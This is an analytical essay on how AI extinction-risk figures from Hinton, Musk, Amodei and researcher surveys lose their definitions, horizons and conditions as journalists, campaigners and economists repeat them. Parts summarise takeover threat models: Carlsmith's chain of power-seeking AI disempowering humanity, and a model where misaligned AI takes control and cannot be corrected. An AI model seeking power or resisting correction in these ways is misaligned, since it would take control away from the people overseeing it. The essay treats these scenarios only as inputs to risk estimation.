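# How casual risk figures from technology leaders travel into policy debate

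## What makes a risk figure casual

A casual risk figure is a number someone puts on a danger in an interview, talk or post without stating a method, and often without defining the event or giving a date. Technology executives and well-known researchers produce many of them, especially about artificial intelligence, and journalists, legislators and officials repeat them. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, gave a typical one in August 2026, when he told CNN that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10 to 20 percent. He also told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess", as Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

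### What a listener would need to know

To use a figure such as "10 to 20 percent", an official would need to know what event it refers to, over what period, under what conditions, on what basis and with how much uncertainty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a technical paper on how AI might bring down civilisation, similarly states that anyone who uses a catastrophe probability must specify the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate.

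Most problems with casual risk figures start with an unclear description of the event. Fortune quoted Hinton giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over", while the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), reported the same range as the chance of human extinction in the next few decades. If extinction would result from a takeover, the two events can be equally likely only if a takeover would nearly always kill everyone.

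Even a familiar figure can be ambiguous. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find at least three readings of a forecaster's "40 percent" chance of rain. It could mean that some rain fell on 40 percent of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain by evening is close to certain, or that rain will definitely fall over about 40 percent of the area. They point out that figures for harm from AI can be similarly ambiguous. If one conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, the chance of at least one harm over a million independent conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Both figures are correct, so a speaker can cite whichever one suits their argument.

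The horizon is the period that a prediction covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". McGreevy (2026) kept the horizon in the headline of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, but CBS News (2026) dropped it from the headline of *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post accurately but then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens the horizon from ten years to about four. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, 10 percent in a decade is slightly more than 1 percent a year, while 10 percent in four years is about 2.6 percent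 a year. Shendruk's article attacks such numbers, so the yearly risk can more than double without anyone wanting to exaggerate it.

A condition is the "if" attached to an estimate, such as "if AI stays unregulated". A speaker might think the chance of disaster is 20 percent without regulation and 4 percent with it, and consider regulation as likely as not. The speaker's overall estimate would then be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4, or 12 percent. The speaker could honestly give any of these three numbers when asked "how likely is disaster?", but a newspaper that prints the 20 percent figure without its condition changes the claim. A figure's event, horizon, condition and stated uncertainty are its qualifiers, the words that limit what it means.

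Someone who meets a figure without its qualifiers can sometimes recover them from its provenance, meaning who first gave the figure, when, in answer to what, and on what basis, but provenance is easily lost too. Hubinger gave the "more than 10 percent" estimate in response to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon. Within days the same Chinese site, 凤凰网, credited the figure to Coxon in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). The article drew on Business Insider's account of a BBC interview in which Hinton commented on the estimate, so the figure had already been relayed several times.

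### Where a probability can come from

A probability can rest on past frequency, a model, or personal judgement. Shendruk's example of the first is the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come mostly from counting the crashes recorded in over a century of airline flights. Tomorrow's chance of rain rests on a model of atmospheric physics, and meteorologists can check their forecasts against a long record. A candidate who comes out of a job interview and says "I'd give it 70 percent" has counted and modelled nothing, but a friend can still learn from the number how strongly the candidate believes the job offer will come. A number that expresses strength of belief in this way is called a subjective probability.

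Human extinction has no observable past frequency. Gasiola and colleagues describe how the two main schools of statistics treat such events. A frequentist may argue that something absent from the data has probability zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the data, and so gets an answer above zero even for something that has never happened. Neither approach gives a regulator much reassurance, because the prior needs some basis other than those data, and a company could abuse the frequentist argument by collecting no data on harm and so observing none.

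Shendruk concludes that p(doom), the insiders' name for such estimates, is "a hunch with a percent sign". That is a fair description of their basis, but whether officials should ignore such hunches is a separate question, and judgement can at least be gathered more carefully than an interview allows. In autumn 2005, with avian flu spreading, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant convened a meeting of public health and technology experts, who answered a survey beforehand. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces the first question, which asked for the probability that the H5N1 virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years. The question defined "efficient" as able to pass through at least two generations of human infection. The answers were still opinions, but they all concerned the same event over the same period because the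 elicitation, the procedure for drawing out the estimates, had specified both.

### P(doom) and existential risk

P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for calculating it and that many experts give no timeframe. Doom can also mean different things. Scribner lists human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and humanity's loss of control over society. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports published values from effectively zero to 99 percent. Some of that spread, though surely not all, may come from people answering different questions.

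The more careful term is existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, and so would a permanent dictatorship or a permanent loss of human control, even if billions lived on. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but, unlike existential ones, allow recovery. By their definition, the Black Death was catastrophic.

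*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives separate probabilities to a catastrophe and to its existential consequences, then multiplies them. If the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 20 percent, and the chance that humanity then fails to avoid an existential outcome is 25 percent, the existential risk from this route is 5 percent. An official who hears "20 percent chance of catastrophe" and writes down "20 percent chance of extinction" has left out the second probability, which reduces the figure by a factor of four in this example. The paper's second route is gradual institutional change, in which people permanently lose meaningful control without any single catastrophe.

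### What a worked figure looks like

The best-known attempt to derive such a number in the open is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined one kind of catastrophe, in which humans permanently lose power to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He set a horizon of 2070 and split the path to disaster into six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true:

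| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
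| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chain rule of probability justifies multiplying the numbers, since P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A), and so on down the list. The premises need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith reported a result of about 5 percent.

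The estimate specifies an event and a date, and its condition is easy to change. Someone who takes it as settled that the systems in the first premise will exist by 2070 can divide out the 65 percent, which raises the overall estimate to about 8 percent. Someone who thinks safety is a much easier problem can lower only the third premise's probability. The numbers let two people find where they disagree, which was most of Carlsmith's purpose in giving them.

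The inputs are still not measurements. He introduces each one with "I'm going to say" and admits that he hasn't thought very much about the last premise. With low-end and high-end inputs, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The method also has known weaknesses. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. They may also avoid very high probabilities, so that each extra premise lowers the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original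 six.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he didn't give new values for the premises. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 percent would be enough to produce that total. So would setting the six premises, in order, at 75, 90, 50, 70, 50 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 11 percent. A reader can't tell which premises changed, so the figure for his later view comes with less supporting detail than the one it replaced.

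*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom) into four component probabilities, but its authors knew of no expert estimates of those components.

### What round numbers convey

Speakers use round numbers to signal that a risk figure is rough, just as people say they'll arrive in twenty minutes and listeners know the time is approximate. Carlsmith did this in writing. His multiplication gave 5.1 percent, but he wrote "~5%" and added that small differences were in the noise. Hinton went further in the interview that 凤凰网 relayed in October 2026, saying that he was not predicting anything and that the point of a number was to show that the risk is serious.

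Because "10 to 20 percent" has a lower and an upper bound, an analyst might take it for something like a confidence interval. A speaker who calls it a wild guess may mean little more than "too likely to ignore", and the listener can't tell from the range alone which meaning is intended.

When asked for a probability, some people answer "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", or that they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys in which far too many people gave "50" as the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies they traced the excess to the open-ended format, in which respondents supply any number they like. The excess disappeared when respondents got a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, warned that such answers cause trouble for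 analysts, who take the 50 at face value. One possible remedy is to ask respondents what they meant, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did in *Measuring risk perceptions*. They had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and also say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know.

These were survey respondents, mostly answering questions about personal risks, and AI researchers may handle percentages better. But interviews and podcasts are also open-ended. When a guest puts the odds of doom at 50 percent, the host should ask whether the guest thinks doom is as likely as not or simply doesn't know.

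Stating the risk in words would be worse. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people on probabilities given in words, numbers or both, using a scheme that assigns a numerical range to each phrase. When people saw numbers, their interpretations matched the scheme better, they distinguished low from high probabilities more reliably, and the fifty-fifty problem shrank. Adding words to the numbers didn't improve the results further. The experiment tested communication, so it supports expressing an existing estimate as a number, but it can't show that the sender had good grounds for the estimate.

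### Quoted, argued from, built in

How much this matters depends on what policymakers do with the figure. A senator might quote it, opening a hearing by remarking that a Nobel laureate puts the odds at 10 to 20 percent. A senator might also argue from it, saying that a one-in-ten chance of extinction justifies licensing AI developers. A finance ministry might build it into its safety budget, multiplying 10 percent by an estimate of the losses and setting the budget by the result.

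The effect of an error depends on the level at which the figure is used. A quoted figure may affect the mood of a hearing and perhaps pull the audience's own estimates towards it. In an argument, the exact value often matters little, because someone who favours licensing at 10 percent would probably favour it at 5. When the figure is built into a calculation, the value matters a great deal. The usual formula for expected risk, which Gasiola and colleagues set out, multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the products. With a single harm, a guess of 20 percent instead of 10 doubles the result, and no later step in the calculation will correct it.

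Legislators can also write probability into a law without adopting anyone's figure. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and it leaves many of the assessments to the companies that make or use the systems. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Act's original impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidelines. A casual figure has reached the third level only if the number itself appears in a rule, a budget or a plan.

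## The extinction odds given by Musk, Hinton and Amodei

Press accounts of AI extinction odds repeatedly cite the 10 to 20 percent given by both Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and the 10 to 25 percent given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. None of the three showed a calculation, and they described different events. The figures are also not fully independent, because Musk took his range from Hinton, and Hinton's range already allows for his colleagues' opinions.

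### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article on his dispute with the head of Nvidia, he gave his first public estimate that year, putting the chance that AI has catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10 percent.

PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. An early draft of its *List of p(doom) values* describes a figure from Hinton as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI goes unregulated. A later draft describes it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years and omits the condition. Hinton may well have said both on different occasions, but readers of the later draft couldn't tell that he had ever given a conditional estimate.

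In June 2024 Hinton took questions from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 percent, but didn't give that figure because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he found 10 to 20 percent plausible. His own estimate and the one adjusted for other people's views are both honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", and they differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

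Quoting either of Hinton's two figures alone misleads readers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his "more than 50 percent" but stops before the sentence in which he defers to his colleagues. News reports usually carry only the 10 to 20 percent, so their readers don't learn that his own estimate is much higher.

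That December a BBC radio interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance. "Not really, 10 to 20 percent," he replied. The Guardian reported in its headline that he had shortened the odds, and 字母榜 likewise wrote that he had raised his figure a year after first giving it. He may have revised his estimate, but his reply fits at least as well with his having meant something vague all along.

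Hinton's time horizon has changed more than his probability estimate. *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 he called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate, said that nobody knew how to make a reasonable one, and added that it would be silly to say 1 percent. He used to think the danger lay 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 years or less. With the total still at 10 percent, cutting the horizon from 30 years to 10 roughly triples the yearly risk, a change the headline figure doesn't show. A month later, according to 字母榜's account of his Guardian interview, his horizon was again "the next few decades".

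### Musk's borrowed range

Musk gave his figure in March 2024 at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference. He said of AI that there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10 or 20 percent. He didn't specify a timeframe or any conditions. Windows Central pointed out that he hadn't explained how he reached the number, but its headline gave only the 20 percent figure.

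In October 2024, Musk used the same 10 to 20 percent range at an investment conference in Riyadh, this time for the chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). AI could go bad in many ways that don't end humanity, but Musk probably wasn't distinguishing between the two.

### How Amodei's figure became a chance of extinction

Amodei gave his range in a podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett in October 2023. He said he had often put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. He was combining the risks of the model itself going wrong, people or states misusing it, and the model provoking conflict between them. He gave no time frame. The word "often" suggests he had used the figure before the podcast, which is its earliest known public appearance.

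On 7 October 2023 Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, posted on X that "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%". An online encyclopaedia article on p(doom), hosted in copy by PrivacyTools, cites this post for the number, so a reader who follows the reference finds Shapira's label for what Amodei said.

In June 2025 *Behind the Curtain*, a column in the American news outlet Axios, defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. It gave Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent and told readers that the makers of AI saw a one-in-ten, maybe one-in-five, chance that it "wipes away our species". Amodei's total had included wars and misuse that could wreck civilisation and leave many survivors, but Axios counted all of it as extinction. Repetition doesn't always push a number up, since the top of his range fell from 25 to 20 percent when the columnists merged it with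 Musk's.

Three months later, at an Axios event in Washington, the outlet's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said. He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

Amodei had declined the term and substituted a vaguer event of his own. In this case, Amodei himself had also reduced his earlier range to its top value. Because 25 and 75 add up to 100, his figures left no room for a middling future in which AI brings moderate growth and a few serious accidents, though he surely doesn't think that impossible. The pair makes more sense as a way of saying "probably wonderful, with a real chance of disaster" than as a worked-out distribution.

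Axios' report of the event, *Amodei on AI*, quoted him correctly in its headline. It also said that the question was about the chance that AI "destroys humanity", and that he had previously given a p(doom) of 25 percent, although in 2023 he had said 10 to 25. Someone who read that description of the question together with his answer would conclude that Amodei sees a one in four chance of human extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster", then explained that he meant a range of things, including badly misused AI.

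A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted the estimates accurately but presented them in a misleading context. After Hubinger put the odds of extinction above 10 percent, the article reported that influential figures had echoed this position for years. Its examples were Hinton on extinction, Musk's "as high as 20%", and Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Only the Hinton example is clearly about extinction.

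Nobody seems to have published Amodei's probability for extinction alone, but another researcher's figures suggest how large the difference could be. If Anyone Builds It quotes 2023 estimates by Paul Christiano, who developed one of the main methods for training chatbots on human feedback. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. If Amodei's 25 percent divided in the same proportion, about 11 percent would be for mass death, less than half the figure that readers of the Axios report would take away.

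### Lists and aeroplanes

Journalists and campaigners often put the figures in a list, which makes them look like measurements of one quantity. Scribner's list for Axios in September 2026 ran from LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. If Anyone Builds It includes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who gave roughly 20 percent when asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. When Shane Legg, a co-founder of the same company, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, he was talking about the year after human-level AI arrives. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, accepted the interviewer's range of more than 10 and less than 90 percent.

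The people who compile these estimates generally know about the problem. PauseAI warns at the top of its current list that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* carries a similar warning and groups people by whether they think anyone can control advanced AI, which shows more of their reasoning than the percentage does. But these warnings are easily lost when someone copies a single line.

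*If Anyone Builds It* objects that the p(doom) figures it collects are ambiguous. Someone may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. The distinction matters to policymakers because the second view implies that policy could still greatly reduce the risk. The site suggests giving several probabilities, one for each way society might respond.

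Comparisons with familiar dangers add meanings that the speaker may not have intended. In June 2025 Axios asked, "Would you get on a plane at those odds?" In September 2026 it imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. PauseAI lists its experts' estimates alongside the risks of a gunshot wound to the chest, weekly BASE jumping and a round of Russian roulette. According to 字母榜, Hinton himself told the Guardian that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

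The plane comparison is fair in that people refuse far smaller risks to their lives than 10 percent, and an AI disaster would put everyone's life at stake. But a passenger can stay at home, and a flight lasts only a few hours, whereas Hinton's 10 percent once covered 30 years. His figure also assumed no regulation. Governments and companies could still change the odds of an AI disaster, while a passenger can't do anything about the odds after takeoff. Somebody who remembers only the plane will imagine that the danger is immediate and fixed, though the estimate implies neither.

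### The same changes in scientific literature

This also happens outside AI, and among scientists as well as journalists. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a single medical claim, that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also injures muscle in people with a disorder called inclusion body myositis. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that addressed the claim. Researchers tended to cite the studies that supported it and neglect those that weakened it. Papers with no data of their own multiplied the supporting citations, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg found the same habits in applications for government research grants, where applicants sometimes used the inflated claim to justify their requests.

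Amodei's figure followed a similar path when an encyclopaedia cited a post that had renamed his estimate. The researchers in Greenberg's study, however, could have checked the claim against laboratory results. Someone who traces an extinction figure to its origin finds a podcast remark, and can confirm what the speaker said but not whether he was right.

Exaggeration can also start before a journalist is involved. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the health studies behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. A third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the study supported. When a release did so, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. The comparison is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but the gap is large enough to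 suspect that they did. Likewise, Musk himself used one range for two events, and Amodei himself dropped the bottom of his range, so it would be unfair to blame reporters for every change.

### From a campaign group's list to an economics journal

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, the economists who wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, took their table of expert values from PauseAI's list. Their model has two routes to doom. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, may arrive, take control of important decisions, and have goals that conflict with human welfare from the start. Or its goals may be good at first, go wrong later, and prove impossible to correct. If p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong at the outset and p₄ that nobody can correct it later, then:

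p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The economists chose values for these components that roughly reproduced each person's published total.

| Person | Arrives (p₁) | Takes over (p₂) | Wrong goals (p₃) | Can't be corrected (p₄) | Result | Value from PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Amodei | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
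| Musk | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10–20% |

In Amodei's row, the first route contributes 1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and the second 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5 percent, for a total of 19.5 percent. The row for Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, has 50 percent at every step and reaches nearly the same total. A total of about 20 percent is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about what will go wrong, and so with very different policies.

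Growiec and Prettner called the experts' numbers "guesstimates", said that readers shouldn't attribute the component values to the people named, and declined to predict the true probability. Their argument doesn't depend on such a prediction. They ask how much a planner acting for humanity should pay to reduce the risk, and conclude that even a low probability of extinction would justify large spending on safety research.

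The economists didn't repeat PauseAI's warning about definitions and horizons beneath the table, and Hinton's figure shows why it mattered. According to PauseAI's entry for him, he recently called *good outcomes* for humanity "Kinda 50-50" and had earlier mentioned 10 percent. The economists' table lists this as a p(doom) of 50 percent, and they explain elsewhere that p(doom) typically means extinction this century. An outcome that isn't good could still be much milder than extinction. Because 50 percent is close to what Hinton told METR he privately believed, the table may be roughly right about him by accident. But *Economic Modelling* published the paper in 2026, so a legislator's aide who wants a source for "Hinton says 50 percent" can now cite a journal article, and few people will trace the figure back to a campaign website.

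### Why repeats are not new evidence

Someone who hears the same odds from five places may wrongly feel that the case is five times stronger, and Bayes' rule shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose an official initially thinks that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. A respected scientist then issues a warning, and the official judges that the scientist would be three times as likely to give it if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. That factor of three, called the likelihood ratio, raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent.

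If the official reads the warning in five newspapers and treats each report as separate evidence, the odds are multiplied by three five times, or by 243 in all. They become 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 percent, although the official has learned nothing new after the first report.

Five copies of one interview are easy to spot. The overlap between Hinton and Musk is harder to see because every list names them separately. Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton, so his 10 to 20 percent is mainly evidence that he finds Hinton credible. Hinton's own range already includes the views of everyone he knows, many of whom have their own entries. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who supports his warning by noting that chief executives in the race have admitted a significant chance of extinction. An official who counts both Russell and the executives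 therefore counts the executives twice.

Hinton's private estimate of "more than 50 percent" would be the better input for anyone combining opinions, because it hasn't yet been mixed with other people's. His 10 to 20 percent figure is more useful to someone who will hear from Hinton alone. If an official judges that the three men's statements together amount to about two independent warnings of equal strength, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of a little over 8 percent.

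Later statements can still add information. When Hinton said on *Newsnight* that the danger might be ten years away instead of 30 to 50, he was reporting a change of view. That should be given some weight as new evidence, while a newspaper's reprint of his 10 percent figure the next morning should not.

### Why leaders state such odds

How much a warning should count also depends on why the speaker gave it. Some people think these men mean what they say, while others think frightening odds are good for business, either because they make a product sound powerful or because they build support for rules that favour the leading companies.

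Hinton's warnings are the hardest to explain as salesmanship. He gave up his job at Google to speak out, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before he had an AI company to promote. Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, wrote that executives choose their words carefully in the media and that he heard the same people express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, but it counts against the idea that they exaggerate in public.

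If talk of extinction sold AI, one would also expect more of the industry to join in. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical", and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called such fears overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, has been the most outspoken. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called doom predictions "hurtful" in September 2026. 澎湃新闻's *“我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026) reported his complaint that Hinton's 10 percent was one famous scientist's intuition, and that its air of authority badly distorted public understanding. Huang is right that the number comes from intuition, and Hinton largely agrees. But Huang sells the chips, so there is as much reason to suspect self-interest in his reassurance as in anyone's alarm.

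The evidence that these figures are commercially motivated is mostly about timing and conduct. Musk gave his Riyadh figure while raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Axios reported that many people took it for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Growiec and Prettner observe that the leaders who quote these odds keep building anyway. This shows that the speakers had something to gain, but not that they spoke in order to gain it. A company about to sell shares also has obvious reasons not to tell investors that its product might kill them. It seems right to treat these interests as Simon Fraser University does. Its chart marks the people who lead or co-founded leading AI companies, and the university describes the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not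 an accusation of dishonesty.

The charge about favourable rules has been made mainly against Amodei. In 2025 he rejected the claim, attributed to Huang among others, that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that he called it an "outrageous lie" and spoke of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 percent within a few years. His father's death explains why he wants AI to speed up medicine, but his own denial does little to settle whether the charge is true.

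Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence of whether Amodei is sincere, though it can be read either way. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Someone sincerely worried about AI would welcome such rules, but so might a rich company that can afford the paperwork more easily than its rivals. Still, the bill's main burden would have fallen on the few companies able to train very expensive models, including Anthropic and xAI, so backing it would have been an odd way to hold back smaller competitors.

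The same person may believe the odds and also notice that stating them brings attention. How much an official learns from a warning depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if the danger were small. Suppose an executive would give the warning with 60 percent probability if catastrophe were coming, and with 20 percent probability if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is three, as in the earlier example. If commercial advantage raises the second probability to 50 percent, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the warning raises an official's estimate from 1 percent to only about 1.2 percent, even if the executive is entirely sincere.

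## Survey figures on AI extinction and the effect of question wording

People who quote the leaders' odds often cite a survey in support, saying that half of AI researchers give at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Most AI researchers don't run an AI company, so this seems to avoid the doubts about executives' motives. The survey is real, but the researchers answered a somewhat different question, and later surveys show that the wording of such questions changes the answers a good deal.

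### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in the summer of 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

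The group told respondents to assume that unaided machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

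*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, later reported that 559 people answered this question, so the 48 percent were about 268 people. A quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, and the median was 5 percent. It is therefore just as true that at least half gave 5 percent or less.

The popular sentence presents extinction as the outcome itself, but as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out, the question isn't specifically about extinction, which it gives as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The sentence also omits the assumption that the machines will exist. A researcher who gives 10 percent on that assumption, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that anyone ever builds such machines, has an overall estimate of 7 percent from this route. The phrase "in the long run" could also mean centuries.

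Some versions are closer to the original than others. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the outcome correctly, but calls the 738 respondents conference "attendees", although they had written papers, and omits that only 559 of them answered the question. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* criticised the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari for repeating a stronger version, in which AI kills us.

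Another question in the same survey provides a better basis for the word "extinction". AI Impacts asked 162 respondents for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10 percent, so at least half of them (81 people) gave 10 percent or more. But their answers also cover futures in which people survive but lose power. When AI Impacts asked another 149 respondents about the same outcome without mentioning loss of control, the median was 5 percent.

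AI Impacts assigned these questions to random subsets of respondents, so numbers like 162 don't show that most people refused to answer, as critics sometimes assume. Using random subsets makes the results noisier without biasing them. The sampling error on a share of 50% is about 8 percentage points either way with 162 answers and about 4 points with 559.

Dropout is a fairer complaint about the 2022 survey, because only 73 percent of respondents finished it. The results for the five-outcome question lack answers from about 179 of the 738 respondents. The share giving 10 percent or more was 48 percent. It would fall to 36 percent if all the missing answers were below 10 percent, and rise to 61 percent if they were all 10 percent or more. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing answers make the claim of "half" less certain.

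### Four wordings in 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. Everyone got the five-outcome question and one of three more direct questions about extinction. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives the results for both years:

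| What respondents estimated | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
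| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

Someone quoting the 2023 survey could therefore say that either 38 or 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, depending on the question. The trend also depends on the wording. On the five-outcome question, the share giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent in a year, which seems to show that researchers had become less worried. On the direct question about AI advances, the mean rose very slightly and the median didn't change.

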